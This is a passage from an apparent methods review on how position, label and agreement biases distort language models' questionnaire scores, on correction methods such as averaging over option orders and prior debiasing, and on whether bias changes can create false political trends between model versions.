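The model prefers X equally strongly in every row, but the averaged probability of X falls from 0.73 to 0.51. With more options, a very strong bias brings every option's share close to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, and the average rating close to the midpoint of the scale. An even average can therefore come from a model with no preference or from one whose preference is much weaker than its bias. Some of the near-uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found after averaging could have the second cause.

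The last column of the table averages the log-odds instead. With *p* = 3, the log-odds are 4 and −2. Their average is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. For more than two options, the researcher averages the logarithm of each option's probability over the arrangements, exponentiates the averages and rescales the results to add up to 1. In a balanced set of arrangements, every option receives each position and label term equally often, so these terms add the same amount to every option's average and the rescaling removes them.

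Khan and colleagues compared the two averages, along with a majority vote, and found almost no difference in accuracy. This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter which average is used for questionnaires, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first, while a questionnaire score can also depend on the size of the preference. Under the choice model with two options, both averages always rank the same option first.

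Averaging flattened the probabilities in Khan and colleagues' results. For the smaller model, the top option's probability averaged 0.68 in single prompts and 0.58 after averaging over four rotations. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect and suggested that averaging works like combining the opinions of several moderately confident experts. The lower probability may still be accurate, because a biased model may be overconfident in each single prompt. After averaging, Khan and colleagues' smaller model was right on 55% of questions, close to its averaged confidence of 58%.

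A compressed version of the same model gives better evidence that averaging can flatten probabilities too much. Storing each weight in 4 bits made the model answer A in 78% of cases. After averaging, its top option had a probability of 0.39 but was correct 48% of the time. Averaging pulls probabilities toward equal values, which would produce this underconfidence, but compression may have distorted them in other ways.

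Averaging log-odds recovers the true preference only if the bias adds to the options' scores. Suppose instead that half the time a model picks the first option regardless of content, and otherwise it picks X with probability 0.73. It then chooses X with probability 0.865 when X is first and 0.365 when X is second. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.62 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.66, both below the true 0.73.

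The additive model also fails for Khan and colleagues' compressed language model. If it held, averaging log-probabilities over the four rotations should give the same answer as averaging them over the four reversed rotations, but the answers differed on 27% of questions. Averaging log-probabilities still left fewer such differences than the other two methods in all eight model versions that had not broken down completely.

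### When the model returns only its likeliest answer

Many studies set the temperature to zero, so the model always gives its most probable answer and averaging combines choices instead of probabilities. With *c* = 1 and a position term of 0.9, the model chooses X in both orders, so the average is 1. With a position term of 1.1, it chooses X when X comes first and Y when X comes second, so the average is 0.5. The averaged probability would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68.

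With two options, an item's average under this method can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averaging over many items gives values in between, but every item on which the preference is weaker than the bias still counts as a tie.

Sampling several replies to each arrangement at a higher temperature avoids the jumps. Zheng and colleagues had no access to gpt-3.5-turbo's probabilities, so they estimated them from 100 sampled answers. Small samples can be a problem when averaging log-odds, because the log-odds are infinite if every reply is the same. An option with a true probability of 0.98 has about a 40% chance of being chosen in all of 50 replies. Adding half a reply to each option's count keeps the log-odds finite but pulls the estimates slightly toward even shares.

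### Estimating the label prior from a few items

PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues built on their model of label priors, avoids asking every item in every arrangement. The researcher first takes a small sample of items, perhaps 5%, and asks each one in all rotations. For each label *i*,

> log prior(*i*) = average over rotations of log P(model answers *i*) + constant

Every option has carried every label once, so the content contributes equally to each label's average and cancels out. This is the averaging of log-probabilities described above, except that the researcher groups the answers by label instead of by content. The researcher then averages the priors from the sampled items, asks each remaining item once, divides each label's probability by its prior, and rescales the results so they sum to one.

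In the earlier example with priors of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the model answers A with a probability of 0.78 in one order and 0.61 in the other, and B with 0.22 and 0.39. Averaging the logarithms across the two orders gives geometric means of 0.69 for A and 0.29 for B, which return to the original 0.7 and 0.3 when rescaled to sum to 1. With four options and a 5% sample, the method uses four prompts for each sampled item and one for each of the rest. This averages 1.15 prompts per item, compared with four when every item is rotated.

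PriDe also assumes that the model's preference between the options doesn't change with their order, and that the same prior applies to every item. The flip rate barely changed in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, which gives reason to doubt that both assumptions hold. Dividing out the prior did make accuracy depend less on where the correct answers were. The accuracy gap between the best and worst letter for the correct answer fell from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points with PriDe, to 8.2 when the researchers combined each order with its reverse, and to 5.3 with both methods.

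Combining each order with its reverse reduced the number of unstable answers, but many of them became consistently wrong. The share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. Opinion items have no answer key to expose this problem, so a stable averaged answer on a questionnaire could still reflect something other than the model's attitude.

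PriDe has mostly been tested on questions with correct answers. The closest test to an attitude scale is by Wang and colleagues, who applied it to Qwen3-8B on sentiment ratings and other labelling tasks. Reversing the scale changed slightly more ratings with PriDe than without it (a difference of 0.7 points). These texts also had correct labels, so the test is still weak evidence of how PriDe would perform on items about a model's own values.

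The method's main advantage, estimating the prior from a small sample of items, is also less useful for questionnaires. A 5% sample of a 60-item scale is three items, too few for a reliable prior, and rotating the five options on all 60 items takes only 300 prompts.

*GYROval* goes slightly too far in concluding that reordering is the only workable remedy for models that return text without probabilities, since Zheng and colleagues ran PriDe on sampled answers from such a model. But they used 100 samples per arrangement, which cancels much of the saving PriDe was designed to provide.

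### Calibration with an empty question

An older method estimates the model's bias without reordering the options. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on GPT-3-era models, replaces the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as the bias. It then divides the probabilities for real questions by these values. The paper reports that this raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy in sorting news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples.

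The method assumes that an empty question is neutral, which may be false. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of asking whether one text follows from another when both are "N/A". The model leans toward "yes" because the texts match, not because it generally prefers that answer. An empty item on an agreement scale could cause a similar problem, because "Neither agree nor disagree" is a sensible response to "N/A". Dividing by the answer probabilities from that item would make the model look more opinionated than it is.

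In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that the method improved the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 6 to 12 points on yes/no questions. On four-option questions, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points and greatly increased the bias. In Wang and colleagues' sentiment tests, the method raised by 3.3 points the share of ratings that changed with the scale's direction.

Bhatt and Ivanova propose averaging each label's log-probability over 100 real questions and subtracting that average. They choose the questions so that each label is correct equally often, so any remaining difference between labels should be bias. Attitude items can't be selected this way. If a model sincerely agrees with most of the statements, subtracting the average would remove its agreement along with its bias. Treating the average as bias is easier to defend when half of the items are reverse-keyed,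 but the two halves must still be equally strong statements of opposite views.

Their corrections also rarely worked outside the conditions in which they were estimated. A correction taken from another model in the same family, or from another prompt format, kept at least 80% of the original improvement in only about 10% of cases. A correction taken from another set of questions did so in 22% of cases. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe's corrections transferred better, but they tested transfer between subjects in similar four-option knowledge tests, and Bhatt and Ivanova set a stricter standard for success. Researchers correcting a questionnaire score should estimate the bias on that questionnaire, with the same model and prompt.

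### Removing the labels or warning the model

Removing the letters eliminates label effects but can introduce a preference for certain wording. For models with accessible probabilities, Zheng and colleagues calculated how likely each option's full text was, adjusted for length, and chose the most likely one. This usually lowered accuracy, and they advise against it. On a rating scale, "Agree" may also be more likely than "Strongly disagree" because it is a more common phrase. The options are still listed in some order, so the researcher would still have to rearrange them.

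Wang and colleagues found that reversing the scale changed many more of Qwen3-8B's ratings when it answered with words such as "positive" instead of numbers. The share that changed was 59.5 percentage points higher, although accuracy in the normal order was about the same. This figure needs checking, because a scoring program that converted word answers as if they were numbers would produce a similar rise. Word answers need no conversion, since "positive" means the same in both directions.

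Telling the model that the options are in random order is easy but seems ineffective. When Zheng and colleagues added this warning to gpt-3.5-turbo's prompt, the bias rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC.

### Objections to shuffling a rating scale

Rotating a five-point agreement scale produces lists such as "Neither, Agree, Strongly agree, Strongly disagree, Disagree". Only one of the five rotations runs in order from one end of the scale to the other. The other four make up four-fifths of a rotated average, so averaging may remove one distortion but add another.

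The study by Xu and colleagues provides some evidence against this objection. Scores averaged over balanced shuffled scales agreed significantly better with human ratings than scores from the normal order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and never significantly worse. However, their scoring guides described each score in enough detail to make sense on its own, whereas "Agree" takes more of its meaning from its place between "Neither" and "Strongly agree".

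Using only the two natural directions of a scale avoids odd-looking lists but doesn't cancel any preference for the ends or the middle. A researcher can check whether this matters by trying both the two directions and shuffled lists on a sample of items. If the distributions of answers are similar, the scheme that needs fewer runs is enough. If the shuffled lists produce fewer strong answers, the model may favour the ends of the list or may handle shuffled lists poorly, and the researcher can't tell which from the average alone.

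Liu and colleagues suggest that, instead of counterbalancing, researchers could list the options from positive to negative, as many surveys do, and treat any effect of that order as part of ordinary communication. This is reasonable for predicting a model's answers in an application that always shows the same list. It is a poor basis for describing the model's personality or values, because the description would change if the application reversed the list. Published scales also run in both directions, so convention doesn't settle which order to use.

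Comparing a model with people is harder. If the human respondents saw only one order, showing the model that order is the closest match, but any difference between their answers then includes the model's larger or opposite reaction to the order. Also showing the model the reverse order, as Weeber and colleagues did, lets a researcher report the matched comparison and check whether it depends on the order.

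Liu and colleagues also object that position bias is hard to identify and that using every order is impractical. But adding just the reversed list, which takes one more prompt per item, is enough to distinguish a bias toward the top or bottom of the list from a bias toward agreement or disagreement.

### What averaging leaves in the score

Averaging over arrangements removes only biases that depend on the arrangement, so averaging over all 120 orders of a five-point scale leaves agreement bias unchanged. It also doesn't remove a preference for "Yes" over "No". Hasan and colleagues suggest that calibration can often remove such a preference, but their questions have known answers, unlike attitude items, which still need reverse-worded statements.

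A preference for moderate wording also survives averaging. If training has led a model to avoid strong language, it will avoid "Strongly agree" in every arrangement, and the average will look like a mild attitude. Changing the wording, for instance from "Strongly agree" to "Agree completely", could reveal this, but it may also change what the answer means.

The average can also hide disagreement between arrangements. On a five-point scale, a model that answers "Agree" in every order averages 4, and so does a model that answers "Strongly agree" in half of the orders and "Neither" in the other half. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the share of orders that gave the same answer was about as good as the model's confidence in a single prompt at predicting whether the averaged answer was correct, and it was better in the compressed models. Attitude items have no correct answers, but publishing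 the results for each arrangement would let readers see which scores depend on a few unstable items.

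## Whether these biases can create false trends between model versions

Researchers often compare the questionnaire scores of successive versions of a model. For example, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) used a political test and a personality test in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* to investigate whether OpenAI had reduced its model's political bias. If only the response bias has changed between two versions, the difference in their scores is a false trend that looks like a change in the model's views.

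The argument that such trends can occur has four premises:

1. Researchers test all the versions with a single layout of the questionnaire.
2. The versions differ in their response biases.
3. The questionnaire does not cancel these biases.
4. The resulting change in the score is as large as the trend that researchers report.

Using one layout for every version controls for bias if all versions have the same bias, because the bias then cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from another. If the biases differ, part of that difference remains in the measured change between versions.

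### How much a change in bias moves the score

A recoded score equals *θ* + (1 − 2*p*)*b*, where *θ* is the trait, *b* is the directional response bias and *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items. Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's gives

> change in score = change in *θ* + (1 − 2*p*) × change in *b*

Suppose two versions have the same level of a trait, but *b* falls from 0.5 in the old version to −0.1 in the new one. If 20% of the items are reverse-keyed, the score on a five-point scale changes by 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36. The table shows how the same change in bias affects scores on other questionnaires.

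| Share of reverse-keyed items | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.60 |
| 20% | −0.36 |
| 28% (the scale for attitudes to change) | −0.27 |
| 45% (the neuroticism scale) | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0 |
| All | +0.60 |

A fall of 0.6 is large compared with the gap between model types in the study by Meyer and colleagues, where the average size of the bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. If the bias moved from one of these averages to the other between model versions, a score with no reverse-keyed items would change by 0.25 and the neuroticism score by 0.025.

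A change in bias can also hide a real change in the trait, so a flat series of scores does not prove that the trait has stayed the same. If *θ* rose by 0.36 while *b* fell as in the example, both versions would get the same score on a questionnaire with 20% reverse-keyed items.

Counterbalancing the options removes the part of *b* that comes from the layout, but the averaged score can still change if a position effect gets stronger or weaker, because a stronger effect pulls the average closer to even shares. In the earlier example, reducing the position term from 3 to 1 raised the averaged probability of option X from 55% to 69%. A new version with the same preference would therefore seem to favour X by 14 percentage points more. Such a false trend can make a view look stronger or weaker, but it can't move a two-option average to the other side of 50%.

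### Whether biases change from one version to the next

On knowledge tests, biases differed between DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė provide more direct evidence for questionnaires. They compared successive releases in ten product lines, again with each model answering as Lithuanian employees.

Each set of answers received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the human data. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight model lines, about the same in one and higher in one. In five of those eight, the drop was larger than resampling noise. Claude Opus, for instance, fell from 0.79 (version 4.7) to 0.74 (4.8) and 0.61 (5.5), although most of the last drop came from the noisiest part of the score. Because the score measures resemblance to a group of employees, these results show that the answers changed between releases, but not that the models'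 own values changed.

The newer models also seemed to give more uniform answers. The standard deviation of a typical item was 46% of the human value in the 11 newer models and 56% in the 36 older ones. This difference is only suggestive, because none of the ten comparisons between the two groups, including this one, remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the same audit, gpt-5.4-mini leaned toward agreement more than people did, by 0.21 human standard deviations, and GPT-6 Luna did so by 0.53. The bias rose by about a third of a standard deviation between these two releases, which also differ in size class.

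However, most of the change in the answers was in the apparent trait rather than in *b*. Between the two models, average agreement fell by 1.0 standard deviation on forward-keyed statements and rose by 1.6 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference between these two changes gives a drop of 1.3 in the apparent trait, about four times the rise in bias. GPT-6 Luna may have portrayed the employees as less positive, or it may have distinguished less well between the two kinds of statement. It also chose the middle of the scale more often, in 45% of answers compared with 33% for the other model.

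A new model version can have nearly the same bias as an earlier one. Decider v1.1 27B, one of the decision models in the audit, gave the same rounded answer as Decider v1 27B 98% of the time, and their agreement biases were 1.09 and 1.08.

Changing how a model returns its answers can affect the results more than changing the version. GPT-6 Luna's agreement bias was 0.53 when it wrote its answers and 1.48 when it returned a probability for each scale point. This difference of 0.95 is three times the difference between gpt-5.4-mini and GPT-6 Luna. The prompts also differed, and the provider may not run exactly the same model for both interfaces. Still, the comparison shows why researchers shouldn't change the interface and the version together.

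In their audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the new models months after the old ones, did not rerun the old ones, and reached some of the new models through different providers. The time gap and the change of provider could explain part of the difference between releases.

### How the Political Compass responds to bias

Many comparisons of political views use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, each with four options from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. The website doesn't publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed the rule almost exactly in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) by submitting 372 random sets of answers and recording the scores.

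They found that 18 statements count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score, and one toward neither. Agreeing moves the economic score left on nine statements and right on the other nine, but the social statements split 12 to 31. A model that always answers "Strongly disagree" therefore gets an economic score of 0.0 but a social score of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian.

The size of that social score follows from how the statements are keyed. Twelve statements keyed in one direction cancel twelve keyed in the other, leaving 19 that all count in the same direction. The two extreme answers to a social statement are 0.47 points apart on average, so each is about 0.235 points from the middle, and 19 × 0.235 is about 4.5.

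The direction is less certain. In another experiment, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise. The models then agreed more with statements about racial superiority, one-party states and astrology, and their social scores moved toward the authoritarian end. This suggests that a model that always agrees would get an authoritarian score, and one that always disagrees would get a libertarian score. That inference would not hold if the extra agreement was concentrated on authoritarian statements.

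When only some of the answers are biased, the direction of the bias affects how far the score moves. Suppose a model would have a social score of −4 if it answered every statement based on its content, but it picks the same extreme option on 10% of the statements regardless of content. If that option leads to the authoritarian end, the score becomes 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 4.36 = −3.16, a shift of 0.84 points. If it leads to the libertarian end, the score becomes −4.04, a shift of 0.04 points.

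On the economic score, balanced keying prevents a constant answer from pushing a model left or right of the centre. But answers that ignore the content still pull the score towards the centre, because they replace answers that would have counted. A model at −5 that ignores the content of 10% of the economic statements, or about two of the 18, would score −4.5 and appear to have moved half a point to the right. This would happen whichever option it favoured and however well the researcher balanced the layout. Any model that starts on the left will appear to move right if it responds less to the content of the statements.

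Milder answers have a similar effect. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61% to 21%. The share of its answers on the left fell only from 71% to 64%. A new version that avoids strong language could move toward the centre while taking the same side on most statements.

### The reported rightward shift in ChatGPT

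The best-known claim of a political trend between versions comes from Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *“Turning right”?*. They gave an adapted Political Compass Test to several versions of ChatGPT. The abstract gives a total of over 3,000 tests, although a news report by Desmarais (2025) gives that number for each model. The versions included GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 and GPT-4-1106, according to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, and all are long out of date.

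Every version scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass, but the newer ones were significantly further to the right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that the shift was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. Liu, Panwang and Gu controlled for language and user interaction, and found no direct link between the shift and changes in the training data. They acknowledge that they couldn't isolate every outside influence. Their abstract doesn't list option order or labels among the controls.

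Statistical significance is weak evidence that a shift of this kind is large. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model answering at random would have a variance of 3.91 on the economic score and 1.54 on the social score. With 1,000 tests of each version, a difference of about 0.17 economic points or 0.11 social points between two such models would be significant. Real models usually answer more consistently, so even smaller differences would be significant.

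Repeating the test also doesn't remove a bias that is present every time. Liu, Panwang and Gu used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the answers already collected. Motoki and colleagues (2023) did the same in an earlier study of ChatGPT's political bias, with 100 answers to each question and 1,000 bootstrap samples. Suppose the layout raises answers by 0.3 points on average. With 100 answers and a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval would extend about 0.1 points on either side of the average, but the average would still be 0.3 points too high. Collecting more answers would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

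Shuffling the questions doesn't help either. It can balance the influence of earlier questions on later ones, but "Strongly disagree" still comes first in every list of options.

Debevc and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much layout can matter. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 300 prompt versions per condition, varying the answer labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers from 1 or numbers from 0) and the order of the options and labels. Order had a statistically significant effect on both scores in all seven models above 1 billion parameters. So did label type, except on Qwen3-8B's social score. With 5,400 prompt configurations per model, nearly any real effect would be significant, so the size of an effect matters more. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the order generally moved it less.

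A shift of a few tenths of a point between versions could plausibly come from the questionnaire's layout, but a shift of two points would be much harder to attribute to it. The layout creates a false trend only if its effect differs between the versions. For example, if it raises the old version's score by 0.4 points and lowers the new one's by 0.4, the score will appear to drop by 0.8 points even if the two versions would otherwise score the same.

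The economic statements are balanced in their keying, so a stronger preference for one option can't by itself push the economic score to the right of the centre. But the ChatGPT versions were all left of the centre, so a rightward shift moved them toward it. This could happen if the newer versions were less left-wing, chose the "strongly" options less often, or responded less consistently to the statements. Separate figures for the share of left-wing answers and the share of "strongly" answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

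*Changing Tunes* (2026) provides some independent evidence of a rightward shift. It tracked answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions based on real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right over time, often when a new version came out. The keying of the Political Compass can't be the cause, because the study used different questions. The timing fits a change in views and a change in response bias equally well, since a new version can bring both. The models also became less certain over time, which would make the same position or label bias change more of their answers.

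### The reported leftward shift with model size and release date

Exler, Schutera and colleagues reported a trend in the opposite direction in *Large Means Left* (2025). They tested Mistral, DeepSeek R1, Simplescaling S1 and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that compares voters' answers with those of the political parties. The models answered each statement in German and in English.

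The prompt always listed the answers in the order "Yes", "Neutral", "No", and its example of the required format used "Yes". A model that favours the first option, copies examples or tends to agree would answer "Yes" more often, and researchers can't separate these causes from support for the statements with this design.

Exler and colleagues gave each model one point of agreement with a party when both gave the same answer, half a point when only one of them was neutral, and none when their answers were opposite. They converted the agreement scores into imaginary seats in the German parliament and calculated how far the average seat was from the centre. A score of 0% is the centre and 100% is the far left.

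The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the larger ones averaged 22%. The Llama 3 models were about 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size. Changing the language moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average, slightly more than the difference between versions.

The reported 3-point difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is very small on this scale and could come from a single answer in each questionnaire. Suppose the seats are proportional to agreement and a model agrees with the average party half the time. On a statement that divides the two leftmost parties from the two rightmost, changing the model's answer from the right-wing side to the left-wing side raises its agreement with two parties by 1/38 and lowers it with the other two by the same amount, which moves its score by about 3 points.

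A change in how often a model answers "Neutral" can also create a difference between versions. A neutral answer gives half a point to every party that took a side, so it doesn't favour the left or the right. If a model with a score of 15% replaced eight typical "Yes" or "No" answers with "Neutral", its score would fall to about 12%. The number of neutral answers can vary by more than eight for reasons unrelated to the model's version. Simplescaling S1, for example, gave 21 in German and none in English.

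Exler and colleagues argue that the difference between languages reflects political preference, and that neutral answers don't indicate a centrist position because such answers tend to match particular parties. Neutral answers can match particular parties only on statements where those parties were neutral. On all other statements, a neutral answer raises agreement equally with parties on both sides.

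The difference between model sizes is larger, and other studies have found it too. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each Political Compass statement, and found a consistent shift with size. Rewording the statements guards against the effects of particular wordings, but it doesn't balance the order or labels of the options.

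Debevc and colleagues come closest to repeating a published trend with counterbalanced options, although they compared model sizes instead of versions. They presented the options in the normal arrangement, with the wording reversed, with the labels reversed, and with both reversed. A model that always picks the same position or label therefore averages out at the centre of the compass. The larger models still leaned toward the libertarian left, so a fixed preference for a position or label can't explain the trend.

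It is less clear that larger models have more left-wing views. Debevc and colleagues point out that a small model may be near the centre because its answers hardly depend on the statements. To check this, they took each model's most likely answer to each statement and calculated how often it pointed in a given direction, which would be 50% by chance. For the economic statements, the table shows the share of left-wing answers each model gave without a persona and, in the last column, how well it followed political personas, averaged over four of them.

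| Model | Left-wing answers, no persona | Answers in the persona's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 76% |

In the Qwen models, the two columns rise together. A model that responds to more of the statements will show any lean more clearly, so better understanding alone could produce this trend. For example, if a model leans left on 75% of the statements it responds to and answers the rest at random, its share of left-wing answers is 55% when it responds to a fifth of the statements and 70% when it responds to four-fifths.

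Gemma 3 27B's result is harder to explain this way. Its left-wing share was 10 points higher than the 12B model's, but it followed the personas only slightly better, so the increase looks more like a stronger lean. The comparison is rough because following a persona also requires knowing what such a person believes.

Counterbalancing can rule out a fixed layout preference as the cause of a trend between model versions, but it does not show that any remaining trend is a change in values.

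### A design that would distinguish real trends from false ones

To check whether a trend is real, a researcher should run the old and new versions at the same time, through the same provider and with the same settings. Providers eventually withdraw old models, so the researcher can test each new version alongside its predecessor while both are available. A series of these paired tests can then link versions that were never available together.

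If an old version answers directly and a new one reasons by default, part of the difference between their scores could come from that change in setting. In Debevc and colleagues' experiments with written answers, Qwen3 models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis with thinking mode on than with it off, though part of this gap may come from other settings that changed with the mode.

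Researchers should give every model version the same arrangements of each item. For an agreement scale, the four arrangements that Debevc and colleagues used are a reasonable minimum, because they vary the order of the options separately from their labels. Half of the statements should be reverse-keyed, and both the reverse-keyed statements and the others should appear in all the arrangements. Researchers can then estimate the trait, the agreement bias and the layout preference separately for each version, instead of assuming that a correction for one version fits the next.

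The table shows how these measurements would distinguish the possible causes of a change.

| What changed between versions | Score in one fixed layout | Difference between arrangements | Score with balanced keying and arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait | Changes | Stays about the same | Changes |
| Agreement bias | Changes unless keying is balanced | Stays about the same | Stays the same |
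| Preference for a position or label | Changes unless keying is balanced | Changes | Stays nearly the same, but may move toward or away from the midpoint |
| Response to the content becomes weaker | Usually moves toward the midpoint | May change | Moves toward the midpoint |

A weaker response to the content of the statements is the hardest effect to distinguish from a real change in the trait, because both can move the balanced score. Comparing answers to opposite statements can help. If a model has become more moderate, its answers should be milder but still consistent, such as "Agree" to a statement and "Disagree" to its opposite, whereas a model that responds less to content should contradict itself more often.

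The researcher should also calculate the uncertainty over statements, not only over repeated replies. If a new version answers just one of 38 statements differently, a thousand repetitions will make that change look certain, but it may not extend to the version's views on other subjects. Resampling the statements shows whether the trend depends on a few of them.

This check would need a modest number of answers. Writing an opposite for each of the 62 Political Compass statements gives 124 items. Asking each item ten times in each of four arrangements would take 4,960 answers per version. Over 3,000 complete Political Compass tests contain at least 186,000 answers, enough to check 37 versions this way.

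If the estimated trait changes by a similar amount in every arrangement, and by more than the uncertainty across statements, the layout probably did not create the trend. If the score changes in the original layout but the estimate balanced across arrangements stays the same, the published trend was false. If the balanced estimate changes only because the answers have become less consistent, the versions differ, but this does not show that their values differ.
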